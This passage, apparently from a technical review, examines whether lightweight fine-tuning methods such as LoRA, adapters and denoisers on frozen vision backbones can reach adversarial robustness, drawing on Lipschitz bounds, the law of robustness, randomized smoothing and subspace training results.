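*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of the eight main layers of an early ImageNet network. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. The paper warns that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds rule them out. Similarly, the theorems of Nern and colleagues on linear heads can guarantee robustness but cannot show that a model is vulnerable.

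The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's true constant only if each layer sends the direction it stretches most into the direction the next layer stretches most. The two can differ greatly, and even the true constant can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose the two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A frozen first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 100, so its constant is 100. A second layer combines the results into a score whose sign gives the class.

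| Weights of the second layer | Score | Product bound | True constant | Smallest change that alters the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | x₁ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 100x₁ | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| (10, 10) | 100x₁ + 1,000x₂ | 1,414 | 1,005 | about 0.1 |

All three networks classify the clean inputs perfectly. The network with weights (10, 0) has a Lipschitz constant 100 times larger than the one with weights (0.1, 0), but the two make the same decisions and are equally robust. The product bound for the (10, 0) network is ten times too high because the second layer ignores the coordinate that the frozen layer stretches most. With weights (10, 10), the second layer uses that coordinate, and an attacker needs to change the input only a tenth as much. All three networks share the same frozen layer, so its constant of 100 does not determine how robust the network can be.

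What matters is the size of the constant relative to the distance between the classes. If a two-class score is s(x) and its constant is K, no change shorter than |s(x)|/K can alter the decision. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves a related result about what is possible. If inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the function

f(x) = [ distance to class −1 − distance to class +1 ] / 2r

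has a constant of at most 1/r, and its sign gives the right class for every input that an attacker moves by less than r. The result also applies to the outputs of a frozen backbone. If attacks move the features by less than half the distance between the classes, some head is robust, however large both distances are. If attacks move the features further than that, the classes may collide, but they need not, because the attacker may be unable to move the features in the right directions.

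A classifier can be robust without having a finite Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes two training points of different classes and a classifier that switches abruptly at the plane halfway between them. The jump makes the constant infinite, but an attacker must still move either point at least half the distance between them to change its predicted class.

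Hua and colleagues found something similar in a real backbone, a standard ViT-B. Bias tuning and linear probing both leave every weight matrix below the head unchanged, so the spectral norms of those matrices stay the same. Yet bias tuning was about 31 points more robust than linear probing on CIFAR-10. New biases can change the local Lipschitz constants by changing how strongly the nonlinear units respond and which tokens attend to which.

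Lipschitz constants do give some indication of robustness. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple CIFAR-10 networks that both have 45% clean accuracy but have Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. As the perturbations grow, the network with the lower bound keeps more of its accuracy. But the networks were also trained with different optimizers, and neither had frozen layers. The comparison suggests that keeping constants low helps, but it doesn't show that large constants in frozen layers limit robustness.

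### What a low-rank update can do to one frozen matrix

LoRA adds an update BA of rank at most r to a frozen matrix W. If the singular values of W are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest spectral norm that any such update can reach:

min over BA of ‖W + BA‖₂ = σᵣ₊₁

The r + 1 input directions that W stretches most span a space of r + 1 dimensions, and an update of rank r must send at least one direction in that space to zero. W alone acts on that direction and stretches it by at least σᵣ₊₁, so no such update can bring the layer's Lipschitz constant below σᵣ₊₁. An update can reach this value by cancelling W's effect on the r directions it stretches most.

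It can also do this by shrinking those directions just enough. The table shows both options for a matrix with singular values 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4.

| Rank of the update | Smallest spectral norm | Singular values after removing directions | Singular values after only shrinking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 0, 8, 6, 5, 4 | 8, 8, 6, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0, 0, 6, 5, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 |
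| 3 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

These reductions multiply across layers. In a chain of 12 such matrices, a rank-one update to each lowers the product bound by a factor of about 15, and a rank-two update to each lowers it by a factor of about 460. The benefit depends on how quickly the singular values fall. A rank-16 update to a 768 by 768 matrix can reduce the norm to the 17th singular value, which helps little if the first 17 are nearly equal.

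The update acts on clean images too. If it removes a direction, the later layers lose whatever clean evidence that direction carried. Halving the gain along a direction halves both the signal and the attack, so their ratio stays the same. The update helps only when the direction carries much more attack than signal. Suppose the classes differ by 0.01 along the direction with singular value 10 and by 1 along the direction with singular value 6, and the attacker can shift the input by 0.1 along either. After the layer, the classes differ by 0.1 along the first output direction, where the attack can add 1, and by 6 along the second, where the attack can add only 0.6. Removing the direction with singular value 10 then loses very little clean evidence and eliminates the more dangerous attack.

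Real networks may have few directions that can be suppressed with so little loss of accuracy. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for directions in image space along which the boundary between one class and the others curves most, averaged over many images. Moving CIFAR-10 images along one such direction made a convolutional network classify almost all of them as frogs, including a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes. Moving frog images along another direction made the network assign them to other classes. Jetley and colleagues conclude that these networks classify images using the same directions that attackers exploit, so suppressing those directions must reduce clean accuracy to some extent.

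However, a loss of clean accuracy does not establish a limit on robust accuracy. Full adversarial fine-tuning causes a similar loss, about 16 points on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. The finding also describes networks after ordinary training and does not show which other directions they could learn to use.

Strictly speaking, a small module can reduce the stretching. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) proposes tuning a network's activation functions while its weights stay frozen, and notes that this gives direct control over the product bound. Halving the slope of 12 activation functions would lower the bound by a factor of 4,096. But it would also weaken the clean signal, so reducing the bound would not by itself make the network more robust.

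LoRA can also protect a network without lowering any spectral norm. A rank-one update can leave the stretching along v₁ at 10 but redirect the result so that it has no effect on the later layers' output. So although the Eckart–Young theorem limits how far LoRA can reduce the norm of one matrix, it doesn't limit robustness. The rank needed for robustness in practice has to be determined by experiment.

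Adapters have more freedom because they are nonlinear. The adapters of Hua and colleagues pass each token through 96 intermediate numbers. For any one token, they can change the response to very small perturbations by a matrix of rank at most 96, so the theorem still applies. But an adapter can cancel different directions in different images, and correcting entangled features would require this kind of conditional change.

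### When an attacker can move the features any distance

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case in which the stretching has no limit. The attacker can move an image's features any distance with a tiny change to the image, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace.

The paper proves that this attacker defeats any classifier that must always give an answer. However the classifier divides up the feature space, there is at least one class for which a step in a single random direction works on almost every example with a probability of at least about one half. The proof uses a ball around the data that is so large that all the data lie close to its centre, relative to its size. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball, so a long step in a random direction from an example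 of that class lands in another class at least about half the time.

A classifier that may answer "don't know" can resist the same attacker. Balcan and colleagues give each input the class of its nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstain. Let r be the distance from the test image's features to the nearest training example of another class, m the number of training examples and n the number of features. For an attacker with one random direction, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

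m · (τ / r)ⁿ⁻¹

With 50,000 examples, 512 features and τ = r/2, this is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁹. In so many dimensions, a random line almost never passes close to a training example of another class.

An earlier version of the work, *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020), tests this rule on CIFAR-10. It uses a ResNet-18 trained to give similar features to images of the same class. A linear head misclassified 5.6% of clean images and 100% of attacked ones. After training examples too close to another class were discarded, the nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 4.8% of attacked images and abstained on 3.3% of clean ones. Without that step, its error under attack was 33.4%.

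The attack in this experiment changes the features directly, not the pixels, so these figures are weak evidence about pixel attacks at 8/255. An abstention under attack also counts as a success here, whereas robust accuracy usually requires the right answer. Real attackers can also choose the direction in which they move the features. Sabour and colleagues moved an image's features next to those of a chosen image from another class, where a nearest-neighbour rule would give a confident wrong answer.

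The theorem gives a valid version of the four-step argument, but only by assuming unlimited stretching. Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction and acknowledge that real networks limit how far an attack can move the features. LoRA and adapters can also change the feature map, so they might prevent such large moves.

Robustness depends on the directions in which the attacker can move the features, as well as how far. Suppose one class has features (1, 1, 1), the other has (−1, −1, −1), and the attacker can change any single coordinate by any amount. A classifier that predicts the class from the sign of the majority of coordinates is always right without abstaining, because the other two coordinates keep their original signs.

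### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

Experiments with denoisers provide the strongest counterexample to the four-step argument. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) placed a small trained denoiser in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and left the ResNet unchanged. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. On ImageNet, the vote without the denoiser was provably right on 4% of images under every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to about 0.5. The denoiser raised this certified accuracy to 33%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) later reached 71.1% by combining an existing image-generating diffusion model and classifier, without training either. The frozen classifier has the same Lipschitz constants with or without the denoiser, so large constants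 do not prevent robustness when something can act before the frozen layers.

The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, p_B the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. No perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the outcome of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 98% and p_B = 2%, R is about 0.51. The formula does not contain the Lipschitz constant of the network. Averaging over the noise produces a new function, Φ⁻¹(p_A), whose constant is at most 1/σ however steep the network is. In practice, the system estimates the probabilities from thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence.

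The vote needs a denoiser because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images. It classified 12% of unperturbed ImageNet images correctly without the denoiser and 60% with it. Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser to preserve the frozen classifier's predictions as well as restore the image, although this left odd artefacts in the restored images. A denoiser without the noise and the vote would be much less reliable, since stronger attacks broke several earlier defences of that kind. The experiments therefore do not show that a small module in front of a frozen network would be enough to make it robust in a single pass.

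In principle, a single pass could be enough if the module were powerful. The module could classify the image robustly by itself and then give the frozen network a stored clean photograph of the right class. If the frozen layers classify the stored photographs correctly, only the module's capacity would limit the system's robustness.

Denoisers vary greatly in size. For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used DnCNN, whose standard 17-layer version has about 560,000 parameters, about 2% as many as a ResNet-50. Training it for that classifier took about 51 hours on four GPUs. Carlini and colleagues used much larger diffusion models. Their ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier has 305 million, while their CIFAR-10 denoiser has 50 million and its ViT-B/16 classifier has 87 million.

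Both papers also suggest roughly how much freezing the classifier reduces certified accuracy. The table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ2 length of about 0.5. It compares each of the two frozen ResNets with a classifier trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser, and each of the other two frozen networks with the same network after fine-tuning on denoised images.

| Classifier | Dataset | Denoiser | Frozen classifier | Trained classifier | Difference |
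|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | DnCNN | 33% | 52% | 19 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | best of three small designs | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | diffusion model | 55.7% | 63.8% | 8.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | diffusion model | 63.0% | 65.5% | 2.5 points |

With a strong denoiser, freezing a standard ViT-B/16 loses only 2.5 points. Carlini and colleagues attribute the Wide-ResNet's larger loss to its weaker tolerance of denoised images, which differ from the clean images it was trained on. This mismatch, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also examines, is separate from the problem of large Lipschitz constants, and brief fine-tuning largely fixes it. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a text-to-image model can serve as the denoiser for CLIP and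 improve CLIP's provable robustness without training data.

These guarantees cover smaller perturbations than most fine-tuning experiments use. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. A guarantee up to length 0.5 covers all per-pixel changes only up to about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3/255 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as perturbations grow, from 29.5% at length 2 to 13.1% at length 3 for the diffusion denoiser on ImageNet. The system may resist larger attacks than the guarantees cover, but these results do not show how a frozen classifier with a denoiser would compare with full adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255.

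## What rank of weight update robustness needs

Low rank limits how much LoRA can reduce the amount by which a single frozen matrix stretches its inputs, but nobody has shown that it limits robust accuracy. In one experiment, raising the rank from 8 to 64 closed about two thirds of the gap to full adversarial fine-tuning, and most of the gain came by rank 32. Theoretical results give a rank at which LoRA can reproduce another network exactly, and a number of parameters that a smooth model needs. Neither result proves that LoRA must be less robust at the usual ranks.

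### Rank, parameter count and dimension

Three measures of a weight update are easy to confuse: its rank (the number of independent directions in which it acts), its number of trainable parameters, and the dimension of the subspace that the method searches. That subspace is the smallest flat space containing every change the method can make, when all the weights are treated as one long vector. The table compares the three measures for a 768 by 768 matrix.

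| What training can change | Trainable numbers | Highest rank of the change | Dimension of the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 589,824 | 768 | 589,824 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 24,576 | 16 | 589,824 |
| 24,576 scattered weights | 24,576 | 768 | 24,576 |
| The diagonal | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| One row | 768 | 1 | 768 |
| The multiple of a fixed full-rank matrix added to the weights | 1 | 768 | 1 |

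Training the diagonal of a weight matrix and training one row use the same number of parameters, but the diagonal update can have rank 768, while the row update has rank 1. The smallest linear subspace that contains all of LoRA's possible updates is the full matrix space, because any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. LoRA can still reach only a thin, curved part of that space.

Doubling LoRA's rank also doubles its parameter count. An experiment that varies only the rank of LoRA therefore cannot separate the two.

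### The rank at which LoRA can copy a network

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, found ranks at which LoRA can turn a frozen network into an exact copy of a target network. They start with a frozen network of L linear layers and a target that is a single matrix W̄. If E = W̄ − W_L⋯W₁ is the difference between the two, and every layer gets an update of rank at most R, the smallest possible error is

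min ‖(W_L + ΔW_L)⋯(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W̄‖₂ = σ_{RL+1}(E)

where σ_{RL+1} is the singular value of E in position RL + 1. Each layer's update adds at most R to the rank of the total change, so L layers together can correct at most RL directions. The result requires certain matrices to be invertible, which is true of random weights with probability 1.

For example, a model with 12 linear layers of width 768 can copy an unrelated target exactly with a rank-64 update in each layer, because this gives 12 × 64 = 768 directions. Rank 63 gives only 756, so some error remains.

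For ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee use M consecutive frozen layers to reproduce each layer of a shallower target network. In all but the last of these M layers, they raise the biases until every ReLU stays on. This makes those layers linear, so they can then apply the result for linear networks. With random weights and layers of width D, rank D/M is enough. A 12-layer network of width 768 can copy a 3-layer one at rank 192, using twice as many trainable weights as the target has. If the target is as deep as the frozen network, M is 1 and the guarantee requires full rank.

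"The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" proves that LoRA adapters with a rank of half the embedding size are enough to make one transformer match another of the same size. That rank would be 384 for ViT-Base, but the theorem does not strictly cover ViT-Base because it leaves out residual connections and assumes square weight matrices.

For robustness, the target is the network that full adversarial fine-tuning produces. If LoRA can copy that network, it can reach at least the same robust accuracy. The usual ranks of 8 to 64 are far below 384, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that LoRA can copy the network at those ranks.

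It also doesn't show that they fail. The proof describes one way of building the updates, and there may be better ones. In Zeng and Lee's tests on small ReLU networks of width 16, updates found by gradient descent had lower error at small ranks than the updates from the proof. Zeng and Lee suspect that their method uses more rank than necessary because it matches the target's intermediate outputs as well as its final ones.

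Only the linear result shows that a lower rank must leave an error, and that error is in copying one particular target network. A different network might be just as robust and need a much smaller change. Even a nearly perfect copy of the target might not be robust. When the update to a ReLU network is below the sufficient rank, Zeng and Lee bound the average error over inputs, but an attacker would look for the inputs where the error is largest.

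### When one direction is enough

In the toy model, a repair can need very little rank. Suppose a frozen layer has two outputs, the average of the 100 weak coordinates and a constant zero. Robust accuracy then cannot exceed 50% at a shift of 0.2.

A rank-one LoRA update can fix this. Let A be the row (1, 0, …, 0), which selects the robust coordinate x₁, and let B be the column (0, 1), which adds it to the second output. The layer now outputs the average and x₁, and a head that uses only x₁ has 90% robust accuracy. The update has 103 trainable parameters.

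The repair works only because x₁ still reaches the layer. If an earlier frozen layer had discarded x₁, no update to this layer could recover it, whatever the update's rank.

With more classes, a linear repair still needs only a low-rank update. Suppose a layer computes Wx, a head H turns the result into ten class scores, and S is the matrix of the most robust linear classifier of x. The update BA must satisfy H(W + BA) = S. If the ten rows of H are independent, we can choose B so that HB is the identity matrix and set A = S − HW. The rank of BA is then at most 10, however wide the layer is.

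Any need for a higher rank must therefore come from nonlinear features that the network computes in its intermediate layers. Each LoRA direction computes one weighted sum of a token's components and adds the result along one output direction. Rank 16 may be too low if robust features need hundreds of new sums in the same layer, but a few corrections may be enough if the layer already computes most of them. Only experiments can show which is closer to the truth for a real backbone.

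### What happens when the rank rises

Yuan and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10 using FullLoRA, their extended version of LoRA, at four ranks.

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52% | 45.10% | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 2.46 million | 85.93% | 45.82% | 2.4 points |
| 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% | 1.3 points |
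| 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82% | 47.12% | 1.1 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% | – |

Even at rank 8, FullLoRA is more accurate than full fine-tuning on clean images, so a low rank is enough for the ordinary task in this setting. However, its robust accuracy is 3.2 points lower than that of full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 improves both clean and robust accuracy, so the gain in robustness does not require giving up clean accuracy.

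Going from rank 32 to rank 64 adds only 0.18 points, which could be chance given the variation between runs. The remaining gap between rank 64 and full fine-tuning depends on the attack. Under CW-20, a 20-step attack whose loss compares the class scores directly, rank 64 scores 50.25% and full fine-tuning scores 50.26%.

Rank, or the parameter count that rises with it, therefore accounts for part of the gap. A run at rank 768 would help to explain the rest, because the low-rank form would no longer restrict updates to the matrices it covers. Any remaining gap would have to come from the parts left frozen or from training.

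Other changes can have as large an effect as rank. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 scores 45.13%, almost the same as FullLoRA at rank 8, despite having nearly four times as many trainable parameters. At equal rank, extending LoRA to the patch embedding and head and adding normalisation gains 1.8 points, close to the 2.0 points FullLoRA gains from an eightfold increase in rank.

Comparing LoRA with the sparse method of Wang and colleagues partly separates the effect of rank from that of parameter count. The sparse method, whose updates have no fixed limit on rank, was 3.0 points more robust than LoRA on CIFAR-10 with about a third fewer trainable parameters. This suggests that rank explains the difference better than parameter count does, but the sparse method also chose which weights to update by their adversarial gradients, which may have helped more than the higher rank did.

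However, high rank alone is not enough. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained only the scales and biases of the normalisation layers. Each new scale multiplies a whole column of the next weight matrix, so the effective change to that matrix can have full rank. With about 40,000 trainable parameters, this method reached 35.64% clean accuracy and 20.97% accuracy under AutoAttack.

A more direct test would measure the singular values of the difference between the adversarially fine-tuned weights and the original ones. If a few were much larger than the rest, a low-rank update could copy most of the change. Yuan and colleagues compared the average sizes of the weights and the distances between networks, but these figures do not determine the rank of the change. For example, a change with one nonzero singular value of 10 has the same Frobenius norm as a change with 100 singular values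 of 1. A rank-16 update could copy the first completely but would capture only 16% of the second's squared norm.

Full fine-tuning may change many directions that don't affect robustness, so even a slowly falling spectrum would not prove that robustness needs a high-rank update. To check, one could take the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, keep only its r largest singular values, add the result to the original weights and attack that network.

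### Evidence from other kinds of training

Some earlier theory suggested that low-rank networks should resist attacks better. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) tested this by encouraging weight matrices to have low or high rank during training. The low-rank networks were often less robust than ordinary networks or those pushed towards high rank, and there was no overall correlation between rank and robustness.

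These results concern the rank of the weights themselves, which usually stays nearly full after a LoRA update. The experiments are therefore evidence against making a whole network low-rank, but they provide little evidence about what rank an update needs.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that, on clean tasks, LoRA matches full fine-tuning of language models on small and medium-sized datasets if it is applied to all the layers, especially the MLPs. It falls behind when the dataset contains more information than LoRA's parameters can hold. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 can be enough, because each attempt gives the model very little information.

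The same reasoning would explain why rank 8 is enough for clean CIFAR-10. The labels of its 50,000 training images contain at most about 166,000 bits, and FullLoRA at rank 8 has 1.27 million parameters. Robust training needs more parameters, because the network must correctly classify every perturbed version of each image within the attacker's budget. The law of robustness is an attempt to calculate how many more.

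### The law of robustness

A model with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit them all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes far more. Suppose there are n examples with d-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, and a model f has p adjustable parameters. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at least ε below σ², then with high probability

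Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. Keeping the Lipschitz constant moderate therefore takes on the order of nd parameters. The result assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

The proof considers one function f at a time, chosen independently of the data. Suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1. Because f is almost constant, it is unlikely to be near +1 on one set of random inputs and near −1 on another. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times that bound. A model with p parameters of bounded size behaves like a collection of N functions with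 log N roughly proportional to p, so a good fit is unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

The argument depends on the noise, because a simple, smooth function might fit noiseless data perfectly. The law holds regardless of how the parameters are trained, so it still applies to a small model trained to imitate a large one.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on the 60,000 images of MNIST, but call the comparison highly speculative. They replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. The law then predicts that a robust model needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at about 3 million.

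### Counting only the trainable parameters

The law would seem to explain LoRA's robustness gap if p counted only trainable parameters. The proof allows this count when the frozen weights were fixed independently of the training data, because the candidate functions then differ only in their trainable parameters. The theorem covers any such family of functions.

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) uses this count for networks with a frozen random first layer. Bubeck and Sellke do not discuss fine-tuning, so applying the count to LoRA on a pretrained backbone is an inference from their theorem. The inference should hold if the pretraining data and the new training data are independent, but it does not hold when they overlap, as when a backbone pretrained on ImageNet is adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet.

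The table gives √(nd/p) for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The effective dimension of 50 is only an illustration. The last column uses a bound from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022), which covers any bounded data but replaces √(nd/p) with √(n/p).

| Method on ViT-Base | Trainable parameters | d = 3,072 (every pixel value) | d = 50 | No isoperimetry |
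|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.72 million | 5.7 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| LoRA, rank 16, queries and values only | 590,000 | 16 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
| Linear head | 7,690 | 141 | 18 | 2.5 |

If every pixel value counts as a dimension, the bound for rank-32 LoRA is about four times as high as for full fine-tuning. With an effective dimension of 50, both bounds are below 1, and without isoperimetry the bound barely restricts even the smaller LoRA. The law's relevance to LoRA therefore depends heavily on the images' effective dimension, which is uncertain.

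The constants weaken it further. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves versions with explicit constants, including one for models with several outputs. The basic bound for a single output is

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ))

where c describes how strongly the data concentrate and Q is p times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term. For rank-32 LoRA on CIFAR-10, with every pixel value counted and c = 1, the right-hand side is below 0.01. A bound this low excludes no useful classifier. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true limit may be much higher, but the proven one has no practical force here.

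The law also may not apply to these networks, because it covers only models whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the noise level as roughly the error rate of a good non-robust model, which is 1.35% for the clean-trained ViT-B of Yuan and colleagues. The adversarially trained LoRA of Yuan and colleagues misclassifies 15.9% of clean test images. Its training error may be lower, but if it is still above the noise level, the law does not apply.

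Even where the law applies, it bounds the Lipschitz constant, and a classifier with a large constant is not necessarily fragile. As Peter reports, von Berg and colleagues (2026) proved a more relevant result for classification, that the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most of the order of p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. Having fewer parameters therefore lowers the limit on this distance. But the result assumes that the classifier fits every training example, which adversarially trained networks often don't.

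### More parameters in the wrong place

Having enough parameters also does not guarantee robustness. Bombari and colleagues studied networks in which the first layer is random and frozen, and ordinary training adjusts only the k output weights. They measured sensitivity as the length of the input multiplied by the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input. As k grows, the law of robustness's lower limit on sensitivity, √(nd/k), falls towards zero, but they proved that for many common activation functions the actual sensitivity stays at least of order n^(1/6), however large k is.

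The bound grows slowly, doubling only when n rises 64-fold. The proof also requires noisy labels and inputs of high enough dimension. In the paper's experiments with tanh activations, adding units eventually stopped reducing the sensitivity.

They then analysed a two-layer network whose first layer is trained, using a linear approximation around the starting weights. With activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as x², the network's sensitivity falls at about the rate the law allows. Where the trainable parameters are and which activation function is used can therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

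The result for the frozen layer describes only the solution that gradient descent finds, so it does not set an upper limit on robustness. When k is much larger than n, many settings of the output weights fit the data, and gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point. The proof does not cover the other settings or adversarial training.

### Robust networks from random weights and small subspaces

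The strongest evidence that frozen weights need not prevent robustness comes from networks whose weights are never trained. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021), Fu, Yu and colleagues searched networks with random weights for a subset of weights that would make a robust classifier. They trained a score for every weight on attacked images, kept the weights with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero. The resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained networks of similar size, or more so.

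This does not contradict the law of robustness, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of fitting the data. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, extended the law to networks with such a mask. They replace p with an effective parameter count:

p_eff ≈ I(mask; data) + expected number of weights kept

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The term I is the mutual information between the mask and the training data. A mask chosen without looking at the data adds nothing, while a mask learned from the data can add a great deal. In their experiments, networks pruned with the help of full training memorised more noisy examples than equally sparse networks pruned before training.

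By the same reasoning, the sparse method of Wang and colleagues may have more freedom than its 3.1 million trainable weights suggest, because the choice of which 3.1 million out of 85 million weights to train can encode up to about 19 million bits. Applying Kumar and colleagues' count here is an inference, since they study weights set to zero, while the untrained weights in this method keep their pretrained values.

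Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, restricted the search much further. They began adversarial training of a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and saved all the weights twice per epoch. From these snapshots they calculated the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then returned to the starting weights and trained again, projecting every update onto those directions:

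w ← w − αPPᵀg

Here g is the gradient, α is the learning rate, and the columns of P are the chosen directions. The single-step training runs, which use one attack step per image, kept 80 directions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, all weights | 37.55% | 0.00% |
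| Single-step, 80 directions | 44.20% | 43.89% |
| PGD-10, all weights | 47.29% | 41.08% |
| PGD-10, in a subspace | 48.37% | 47.88% |

Adjusting 80 numbers was enough to reach 44% robust accuracy, so a robust solution can lie in a subspace of very low dimension. The weight update itself need not have low rank, because each direction in that subspace changes weights throughout the network, and nothing limits the rank of that change within a layer.

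The 80 directions also came from an earlier run that trained every weight on the same data. Together they contain almost 900 million fixed numbers, which carry information about the weight changes needed for adversarial training. A lightweight method that starts from a standard backbone doesn't have this information. The experiment shows that a good small subspace exists, but finding it required the full training that lightweight methods are meant to avoid.

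In both comparisons, the restricted network was more robust than the unrestricted one, although training all the weights could have reached the same solution. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. When they trained all the weights, the gradients for individual images suddenly grew and robust accuracy on new images fell. Restricting the updates to the subspace kept those gradients small.

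## How far the weights have to move from their starting point

LoRA limits the rank of a weight update but not its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which measures how far the weights have moved from their pretrained values. For example, if we add 1 to every entry of a 768 by 768 matrix, the change has rank 1 and a norm of 768. If we instead add 0.001 to every diagonal entry, the change has rank 768 but a norm of only about 0.03.

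Some theory suggests that a network cannot become robust while its weights stay close to where they started, but the proofs cover only networks with random starting weights. If the result also held for pretrained networks, and lightweight training moved the weights very little, it could explain part of the robustness gap. The evidence on trained starting weights is mixed.

### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

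When the weights w move only slightly from their starting values w₀, the network's output is close to a linear function of the change:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇_w f(x; w₀) measures how strongly each weight affects the output for the input x. It depends on the input and the starting weights but not on the training that follows, so it acts as a fixed set of features, one per weight. Training only adjusts how much each feature contributes to the output. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018).

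In the model f(x) = abx, with a and b both starting at 1, the linear approximation is accurate for small weight changes but not for large ones. If both weights rise to 1.1, the output is 1.21x and the approximation gives 1.2x. If both rise to 3, the output is 9x and the approximation gives 5x. The accuracy of the approximation also depends on the scale of the model's output. Chizat and colleagues showed that essentially any model whose output starts near zero can train lazily if that output is multiplied by a large enough factor, because tiny weight changes then change the output enough.

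The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes these fixed features by comparing them for pairs of inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x; w₀) · ∇_w f(x′; w₀)

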